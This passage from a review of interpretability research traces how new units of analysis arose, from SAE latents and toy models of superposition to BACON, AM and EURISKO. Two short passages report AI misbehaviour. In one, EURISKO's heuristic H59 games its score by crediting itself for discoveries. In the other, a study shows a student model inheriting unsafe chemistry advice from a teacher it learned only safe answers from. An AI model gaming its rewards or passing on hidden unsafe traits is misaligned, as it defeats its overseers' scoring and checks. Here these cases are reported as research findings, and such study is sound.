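so knowing $x$ almost fixes $y$, and rotating the axes doesn't help. Real data never meets the definition exactly, and they replaced it with two scores that measure how close a set of points comes to splitting.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for multi-dimensional features such as circles. An SAE could describe a circle with a few latents that are active together, but the sparsity penalty discourages this. It tends to learn many latents with similar directions, each pointing to a different place on the circle. The researchers therefore grouped similar latents, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the researchers' scores. The SAE's dictionary already contained the evidence for the new unit, but a researcher labelling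 latents one at a time would have seen separate entries for separate days.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of that layer's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have them without being able to do the task.

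Later work has weakened the case for this particular circle. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama reasons about days and months by adding in base 10, not on the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested the 2024 paper's idea that points between two days might stand for times of day. They gave a model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation as far as halfway along the ring towards the next day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the ring changed it by between one and two hours.

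They also wrote prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days. Greater uncertainty mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring rather than around it towards the other day. They caution that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to something continuous like colour.

The curve for the number of characters in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues described in 2025, remains a stronger case for manifolds. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds an example that is awkward for SAEs. It describes a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" to poor ones such as "wire". The automatic labels for the 23 SAE latents that rebuild the curve include words beginning with "Hor", the statistical term "correlation", Norway, and human evolutionary history. None of the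 labels mentions rhyme, and labeling any single latent more carefully would not reveal the pattern.

Goodfire's researchers also trained a small model to predict the next image of a car rolling in a valley. The car's position lay along a curve in the activations. When they moved an activation from one point to another along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to another place. Both tests support the claim that a curve can be a better unit than a direction for some quantities. Neither shows how much of a large model consists of such quantities. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few that they could interpret.

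### Splitting the weights

The proposal to split the weights addresses several complaints about SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had already raised the most basic one, that activations reflect the input text as well as the network. Patterns in language can pass through the first part of a network and appear in the SAE's dictionary, even if the network does nothing with them. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. The other main complaint is feature splitting.

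In 2025 Braun and colleagues, and then Bushnaq and colleagues, proposed parameter components, which are parts that must add up to the network's weights. This requirement limits splitting. The weights also stay the same whatever text goes in, which weakens the complaint that units depend on the data used to find them. Both complaints still apply in part, because the methods use a sample of inputs to decide which components matter, and that sample could shape the result.

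Researchers had looked at weights long before this. In 2020, Olah and colleagues traced curve detectors by reading the weights between neurons, and rebuilt a curve detector by setting all the weights by hand. But they used weights to connect units they had already chosen. Researchers took another five years to make a piece of the weights the unit of analysis. It is too early to say whether the new unit would avoid the problems of SAEs in a large language model.

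### Work from 2026 that breaks the sequence

It would be easy to read this history as steady progress away from neurons. Arora and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They compared neurons with SAE latents as parts for building circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, on a standard set of sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured how well a circuit $C$ stands in for the whole model $M$ by

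$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb form. $m(C)$ is measured with every part outside the circuit held at its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ with every part held at its average. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit, and 0 with everything averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the parts in the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

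Earlier researchers had found that circuits made of neurons needed far more parts than circuits made of latents. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices in the earlier comparisons. The first was to use each MLP's output, the shorter list into which it compresses its neurons' activations before adding them to the running total. The entries in that list are not neurons, and using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a noisy method for estimating each part's influence. Replacing it closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

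They also repeated the city, state and capital example with neurons and found small sets that represented the step from city to state. So part of the case against using neurons as units came from measuring them in the wrong place. This removes one reason for accepting an SAE's reconstruction error. The finding that most neurons are hard to label still stands, because a circuit can have few parts that are each hard to interpret.

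In July 2026, Anthropic's Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It opens with an analogy to the human mind. People can report and reason with only a small part of their brain's activity, and global workspace theory holds that conscious access works by sharing a few representations widely while most processing stays out of reach. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures each activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. The tool picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and the researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

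*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted online, gives the example of "France", which Claude can use to recall the country's capital, currency or continent once it is active in the J-space. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed much of the theory behind the work, discussed the results with a member of the team while it was in progress. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

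Researchers select J-space representations by what the model can do with them, rather than by sparsity or shape as with the other units. These representations therefore cover only part of the network. Speaking fluently, using grammar and recalling simple facts mostly don't involve them. An analogy from another science seems to have led researchers to this unit, whereas in other cases an anomaly did.

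*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the SAE's goal of rebuilding an activation but replaces the list of latents with text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, trains the two together. The motivation is that somebody still has to interpret the output of SAEs and similar tools, which "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it.

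Training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second model, whether or not they are true, so they may be false. The paper's abstract says they read as plausible interpretations, but plausibility is a weak standard given the results on random networks. It is also debatable whether a paragraph of text counts as a unit, since it doesn't divide the activation into parts that a researcher could remove one by one.

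### How long the anomalies stood

| New unit | Anomaly or shortcoming | Reported | Unit proposed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | One neuron responds to unrelated things | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| SAE latents | Neurons for one thing carry signals for another, and nobody can list the directions | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| Transcoder latents | SAE latents leave out what the MLP computes | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
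| Feature manifolds | Small networks arrange numbers in circles | 2022 | 2024 | 2 |
| Parameter components | The number of latents depends on the dictionary's size | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |
| J-space representations | None; an analogy with conscious access | – | 2026 | – |
| Written descriptions | Someone has to interpret each latent | 2023 | 2026 | 3 |

These dates are rough. If directions are dated to Smolensky in 1986, the unit is three decades older than its anomaly. The gaps are also partly due to how few people worked on interpretability in 2017, which meant an idea could go untried for a long time.

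Still, researchers had plenty of anomalies. Bricken and colleagues reported splitting in the same paper that made the case for SAEs, and explained it in a way that kept the latents. At least three groups had seen circles or helices before Engels and colleagues wrote a definition that could be used to find new ones. In the years between, researchers tried approaches that failed, such as training networks without superposition, and worked on making old mathematics run on billions of activations. The problems with SAEs also gave little hint of what should replace them. Different researchers took them as reasons to look for curves, split the weights, go back to neurons or use plain text.

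An agent that notices and reports an odd latent would be doing what people did early and often. To invent a new unit, it would also have to propose another way of dividing the network, give a procedure for finding more parts of that kind, and run a test in which the old unit could have done better.

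## Small constructed models in which new units were worked out

In 2020 superposition was a guess about why several dog neurons in InceptionV1 each carried part of a signal for cars. Olah and colleagues could not check the guess in that network because nobody had a list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore built their own networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A toy model is a small network that researchers build or train so that they know what it should represent. They write the list of features, so they can count how many the network kept. They can also change one property of the data, such as how often each feature occurs, and train again. The finished network is small enough for a person to read every weight.

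### The model

Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues ask the reader to picture $x$ as the activations of a much larger, ideal network with one neuron for each feature. The toy network has to squeeze $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

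$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in $h$. To rebuild feature $i$, the network measures how much of $h$ lies along $W_i$. If $W_i$ overlaps with another column $W_j$, some of feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$. The researchers call this interference. A negative bias $b_i$ removes small leaks, and a positive one lets the network output an average value for a feature it hasn't stored.

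Training reduces the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues chose sparse features because they think most features of language are rare. For example, language models have learned about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

They compared this model with one that lacked the final ReLU. Given 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model always stored the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the researchers made the features rarer, the ReLU model also stored extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it stored them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and later in more complicated arrangements. So the experiment isolated two conditions for superposition,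 rare features and a nonlinear step after the compression.

Overlapping directions alone are easy to produce, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition more strictly. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, and $h$ is a single number. Each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, independently of the other, and both are equally important.

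One option is to store the first feature and give up on the second. With $W = [1, 0]$ and a bias of $p/2$ on the second output, the network copies $x_1$ perfectly and always outputs the mean of $x_2$. The cost is the variance of $x_2$. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has mean $1/2$ and mean square $1/3$, so $x_2$ has mean $p/2$ and mean square $p/3$, and the cost is

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

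The other option is to give the features opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$, with zero bias. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each too low by 0.3. Each output is always too low by the smaller of the two feature values.

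The smaller of two such values exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$, so its density is $2(1-t)$ and its mean square is

$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 2\left(\tfrac13 - \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac16$$

Two outputs make this error, and both features are active with probability $p^2$. The cost is $p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac16 = p^2/3$. Opposite directions win when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{4}{7}$$

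At $p = 1$ the first loss is $1/12$, the variance of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. At $p = 4/7$ both losses are about 0.109. At $p = 0.1$ they are about 0.031 and 0.0033, so sharing the dimension makes the loss roughly nine times smaller. This improvement comes mostly from the ReLU. Without it, the weights $[1, -1]$ would give errors of $x_2$ and $x_1$ and a loss of $2p/3$, the same as outputting zero for both features.

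The same calculation works when the second feature has importance $I$ and the first keeps importance 1. The loss is then $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ if the features point in opposite directions, $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ if the second feature is dropped, and $p/3 - p^2/4$ if the first is dropped.

| $p$ | Cost of keeping one feature ($I = 1$) | Cost of opposite directions ($I = 1$) | Values of $I$ for which opposite directions win |
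|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.057 to 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.005 to 198 |

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of $p$ and $I$, with $I$ running from 0.1 to 10. The networks dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and the researchers call this a phase change. The change is abrupt because, in the formulas, each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where two curves cross.

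The threshold of $4/7$ comes from comparing particular sets of weights, and training can produce others. In a comment on Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly. He found a further solution for features that are common and important, in which both weights are about 0.71 with the same sign. Each output is then the average of the two features, and the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as for storing one feature and guessing the other. He also found that the best weights can change gradually with sparsity, so a trained network's weights need not be exactly $[1, -1]$.

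The threshold also depends on how the features are distributed. Shi and colleagues work the same case with features that are either on or off. Representing features in opposite directions then gives a lower loss than dropping one when $p < 1/2$ if the model outputs zero for the dropped feature, and when $p < 1/3$ if it outputs the mean. In every version, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$ and the loss from overlap shrinks with $p^2$, so overlap gives the lower loss once features are rare enough.

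### Pentagons and fractions of a dimension

When a network has two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, training arranges the feature directions in a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at 1, its projection is about 0.31 on each of the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 on each of the two far ones. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a slight negative bias reduces the positive ones. Making one feature rare enough causes the pentagon to collapse into two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represents the fifth feature.

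A larger experiment produced a result that nobody had predicted. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and plotted the average number of dimensions per stored feature as sparsity changed. They expected a smooth curve, or at least had no reason to expect anything else, but it stuck at 1 and at 1/2. To see what individual features were doing, they defined a new quantity, the dimensionality of a feature:

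$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In the pentagon the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 \approx 2.5$, so each feature scores $2/5$, and the five scores sum to 2, the number of dimensions. When the researchers plotted $D_i$ for every feature, the points clustered at the values for pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and a few other shapes.

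This is a small example of an anomaly that led to a new concept. According to the paper's contribution statement, Elhage noticed the sticking points, Chris Olah defined dimensionality, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer then worked out the shapes. Dimensionality was not wholly new. Fred Zhang pointed out in another comment that it nearly equals the leverage score, an established measure in numerical linear algebra, when the directions are well spread out.

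Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and probably depended partly on their setup. Their caution seems right, because Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes.

### What later researchers did with toy models

If features overlap in this way, finding them again becomes the known mathematical problem of recovering a long sparse list from a short dense one. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces SAEs to this link with older mathematics. Researchers could also test SAEs in the toy setting. In a comment on the 2022 paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge describe generating data from features they chose and training an SAE on it. The SAE learned directions almost identical to the ones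 they had used. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, and they could not tell whether the method or the training was at fault.

The 2022 paper also tested whether a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network that gives each feature its own neurons needs two per feature and can handle only 20. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among features and handled more than 20.

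Elhage and colleagues worked out part of how the model did this. One neuron might read feature $a$ with weight 2 and feature $b$ with weight −1/2, then write to the outputs for $a$ and $b$ with weights 1/2 and 2. If $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, the neuron's activation is 0.5, and it writes the correct 1 to $b$'s output and an unwanted 0.25 to $a$'s. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, it writes the correct 1 to $a$'s output and an unwanted 4 to $b$'s. In that case, a second neuron pushes $b$'s output far below zero, and the final ReLU turns the result into zero.

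In 2025, Braun and colleagues built a later toy model of computation to test methods for splitting weights, and it seemed to them to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that a connection carrying the input past the neurons had unintentionally mixed the features in the training target. The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when they removed the mixing.

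*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that after researchers removed the connection, the network trained with squared error computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100 functions. One error of 1 gives a smaller loss than two errors of 0.8 under squared error (1 against 1.28), but a larger loss under the fourth power (1 against 0.82). According to Shi and colleagues, the network used 5 to 7 neurons for each function, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The researchers misread the mechanism even though they knew the features, but they could settle the matter by deleting one term and training again, which is rarely possible in a language model.

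Absorption is also easier to understand in a small case. Suppose "Arabic script" and the prefix "al-" have orthogonal unit directions $a$ and $b$, and "al-" never occurs without Arabic script, so the activation for "al-" is $a + b$. An SAE with latents for $a$ and $b$ sets both to 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with latents for $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ activates only the latter, at $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second SAE, whose Arabic-script latent stays at zero on "al-". Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Tang and colleagues that finds mechanisms relevant to absorption in the training objectives of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders.

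*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related fault in other toy models, where SAEs learn the wrong features if the researcher allows the wrong number of active latents. In one test, with 50 known features in 40 dimensions, the latents' directions were least similar to each other when the number of active latents was about right. Researchers can also look for this signal in a real network, where they don't know the right number.

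Bushnaq and colleagues used the 2022 model as a test for parameter components. They take the correct answer to be one component per feature, containing that feature's column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. In the two-feature case, $[1, -1]$ splits into $[1, 0]$ and $[0, -1]$. When $x_2$ is zero, deleting the second component leaves $h$ unchanged, so that component is unimportant for that input under the definition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the shapes best at intermediate sparsity.

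In most of this later work, unlike in the 2022 paper, the researchers already had the unit, or a method for finding it, and used a toy model to check the method against a known answer. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark made of synthetic features, serves the same purpose. Overlapping directions and computation with shared neurons are better examples of concepts that people worked out in the toy model itself.

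### What a toy model cannot settle

A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition, and their model accounts for a pattern in real neurons, which often have one clear meaning at high activation and several at low activation. Other mechanisms can also give neurons several meanings, a property called polysemanticity. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights can put several features on one neuron, and training can leave them there, even though the network has room for every feature. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network each mechanism causes, and researchers still dispute how much superposition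 real networks contain.

A more serious limit is that the builder decides in advance what a feature is. In the 2022 model, a feature is one number that varies independently of the others. Nothing in such data would lead a network to form a curve for the days of the week. The assumption of independence also matters. In the standard account, interference is noise for the ReLU to remove, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference helps to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this, since their correlated features sometimes merged. They also warned against settling on a definition of "feature" too early, and the definition they preferred referred to the neurons of a sufficiently large network.

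A constructed model's features can surprise its builder if the task doesn't specify them. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but only with a nonlinear probe (a small network trained to read out a property), which seemed to be evidence against using directions as a unit. Olah suggested that the transformer might be using directions for a different set of features. Neel Nanda, who had independently come to the same view, found that a linear probe worked once he labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When he changed the represented board along those directions, the transformer played moves that were legal on the altered board.

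When the linear probe failed, the better response was to keep the unit and change the labels, although such a failure might have prompted a new unit. An agent that proposed a new unit after every failed probe would have been wrong in this case.

### Whether an agent has built one

A brief search of preprints found no case in which an AI agent designed a toy model to explain an anomaly. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest example, a system that generates hypotheses about how AI models work, runs experiments, checks the results and revises. The case studies used Claude Opus 4.7. In Pythia-1B, the system identified one attention head that mattered for reporting what another person believes. Setting that head to zero cut accuracy on such questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Pythia-1B is an existing network, and the attention head is a unit built into its architecture.

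Another of their studies is more like a toy model, because the system planted a known cause and compared the result with a control. It trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the teacher's safe answers, and trained a "student" on them. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But the design extended published experiments on the same effect. The networks were also full-sized, so nobody could read the whole mechanism from their weights.

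Agents would probably have little trouble running toy experiments, since the networks are tiny and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the 2022 results "with very little fuss". Before the original experiments could be run, though, someone had to decide that rare features, a narrow layer and a ReLU were enough to reproduce the puzzle and that the rest of a real network could be left out. According to the paper's contribution statement, Olah suggested the model and Elhage ran it. In the studies by Wang and colleagues, people set the research objectives and the criteria for success, and those objectives concerned existing models. The lack of an example may therefore mean only that few people have asked an agent to build a toy model.

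## Early discovery programs and the representations they were given

The researchers who wrote the first programs for scientific discovery, in the 1970s and 1980s, decided in advance which descriptions a program could search by choosing its data and code, much as the builder of a toy model decides what its features are. Their work raised the representation problem, the question of who or what chooses the vocabulary in which a discovery program searches.

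### BACON and Kepler's third law

Patrick Langley presented the program BACON in 1977 and developed it further with Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. BACON takes columns of numbers and looks for a formula that connects them. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, list the three rules it applies to simple cases:

- If X rises as Y rises, define the ratio X/Y and compute its values.
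- If X rises as Y falls, define the product XY and compute its values.
- If X is nearly constant, propose that it always has this value.

BACON treats a column it has computed just like a column of measurements, so the rules can build on their own output.

*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that one version of the program found Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

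| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 1.000 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.45 | 0.324 | 3.090 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P². For Jupiter this is 140.6 divided by 140.7, or about 1, and the other planets give the same value. The rules also allow steps that don't produce a constant. For example, D²/P rises with P, but their ratio, D²/P², falls from 1 for Earth to 0.105 for Saturn.

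BACON was given D and P, the planets' distances from the sun and their orbital periods. In *BACON*, Langley describes an artificial universe of moving objects in which the programmer specified both the laws and the basic attributes, such as position, colour and velocity. He lists as a limitation that the program had special knowledge that time and objects are useful things to generalise over. The observations Kepler used recorded where planets appeared in the sky from Earth, not their distances from the sun. Someone had to put the sun at the centre and work out each orbit by geometry before D could be calculated.

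### Whether people had done the hard part

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) say they think the difficult part of discovery is turning a confusing situation into a useful description. Their main objection to BACON and some other AI programs is that the builders did this part by hand. They doubt that Kepler would have needed years to find his law if he had started, as BACON did, from a list of distances and periods.

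Chalmers and colleagues think perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so they reject the idea that another program might one day supply the description for BACON to work from. Their own model, Copycat, solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does mrrjjj change to?" Someone who looks only at the letters might answer mrrkkk, while someone who sees that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3 might answer mrrjjjj. There is little reason to count the letters until one tries to match the two strings, so the best description depends on the comparison. Copycat chooses among descriptions much more flexibly than BACON does, but it too depends on concepts supplied by its programmers, including "successor", "group" and "length".

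In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using search methods similar to BACON's. This supports Simon's claim that BACON models part of how people find laws. It also helps the critics' case, because if 4 of 14 people can find the law from two columns of numbers, finding the formula was probably not what delayed Kepler.

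Langley and Zytkow claim only that the programs' methods suit the early stages of a field, when scientists know little about it. They describe defining new terms as a simple form of changing the representation. Their best example is specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm a given mass of a substance by one degree. BACON.4 analyzed data from experiments in which two liquids at different temperatures are mixed. The constants in its laws vary with the liquids, but a label such as "mercury" cannot go into a formula, so BACON.4 gives each substance a number copied from one of the constants measured when that substance was mixed with water.

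BACON gives each substance a number taken from a constant it found in the data, so a law connecting the number to that same constant would be empty. But BACON also checked the numbers against data that played no part in defining them. They are linearly related to two other constants, and they still work when mercury replaces the water in the first container. The numbers are specific heats. On a scale where water is 1, mercury's is 0.0332 and ethyl alcohol's is 0.456. Specific heat is a better candidate for a new unit than D³/P², which anyone can rewrite in terms of D and P without loss. Without specific heats, ten substances would need a constant for each of 45 pairs instead of ten numbers. People had still chosen to record the type of substance, the masses and the temperatures.

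FAHRENHEIT, a successor to BACON, shows how a fixed vocabulary can hide a simple explanation. It tests where a law stops holding and then looks for laws that describe the limits. For 0.1 kg of water at temperature $T_W$ and 5 kg of mercury at $T_M$, it found that the mixing law holds when

$$-0.6\,T_W \le T_M \le 160 - 0.6\,T_W$$

These limits are correct, but they are just the points at which the mixture's final temperature reaches 0 or 100 degrees, where water freezes or boils. FAHRENHEIT could not state them this way because it described limits only in terms of the quantities the experimenter sets, and the final temperature is a result of the experiment.

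### AM and EURISKO

Doug Lenat's program AM worked in mathematics without measurements and made new concepts by editing old ones. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, it started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, that proposed tasks and ranked them in a single list.

AM stored each concept as a record, with slots for information such as examples, generalisations and how valuable the concept seemed. The definition slot held a short Lisp program that returned true for examples of the concept. The definition of "set of sets" checked that $x$ was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which AM stored as a new concept and could then explore.

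AM arrived at numbers through an equally small edit. A Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then applies itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison of first items, the test returns true for any two lists of the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. AM went on to reach multiplication, prime numbers, the theorem that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many of its other concepts were useless, such as an operation that tested whether $x$ equalled $y$ and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a set.

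AM eventually stalled. Its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful. It also could not form new heuristics for the subjects it had reached.

Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that representation played a crucial role in AM's success. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that AM was actually searching a space of short Lisp programs, and that Lisp is so close to mathematics that many useful mathematical ideas are short Lisp programs. He says this makes AM's success look much more like a fluke. He also thinks AM's discovery of arithmetic means little, because he had given it the concept of a bag (a set that can contain repeats), which is the natural way to represent the arguments of arithmetic functions.

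Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, which made it a poor basis for further research. A reader can't judge what a program found without knowing what it started with. Lenat listed about 240 rules but coded some of them together in large blocks, so the program contained only about 150. Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

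Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics as concepts too, so it could edit them in the same way. Early results were terrible, because a heuristic's IF and THEN parts could each be over a page of Lisp. He replaced these two slots with many narrower ones, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to produce useful heuristics.

A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so EURISKO tried to generalise it by replacing an AND in its conditions with OR. The new version appeared to be relevant more often but never actually was. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It recorded how well each rule performed and permanently kept the one about AND and OR.

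The scoring also went wrong when one heuristic, H59, reached 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared. Lenat had to put some code where the program couldn't change it.

EURISKO came closest of these programs to changing a unit of analysis, because it could extend its own vocabulary. Under one rule, it tried to split any slot that held three times as many entries as the average slot. When EURISKO worked on chip design, the slot called Parts held dozens or hundreds of entries per device, so the program replaced it with slots for gates, doped regions and other components. These components already had recognisably different formats, so the split relied on distinctions already in the data. Lenat says EURISKO rarely made such changes, though he considered them among the most important things it could do in the long run.

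EURISKO depended for most of its work on what Douglas Lenat typed in. It won two national tournaments for designing fleets of imaginary warships after Lenat had added 146 concepts by hand, including armour, agility and each type of weapon. He also removed rules he disliked every morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%. In mathematics, where people had long since chosen the vocabulary, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. It found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

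Lenat and Brown wrote in 1983 that devising a suitable representation during the search is as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge from people into a program (quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat*, 2023). Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) notes that AM did not fulfil its promise. It draws a similar lesson from EURISKO, that the form of a program's descriptions must closely match their meaning.

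### Programs that invent predicates

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that addresses part of this problem. The user gives a program background facts and positive and negative examples, and the program searches for logical rules that imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The rules use predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is the mother of".

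*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to the field, uses grandparents as an example. Suppose the background contains only "mother" and "father". A program that can use only these needs four rules, one each for mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. Each rule has a conclusion and two conditions, so together they contain 12 statements, called literals. If the program invents a predicate, called inv, it needs only three rules:

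- A is a grandparent of B if inv(A, C) and inv(C, B) are both true for some C.
- inv(A, B) is true if A is the mother of B.
- inv(A, B) is true if A is the father of B.

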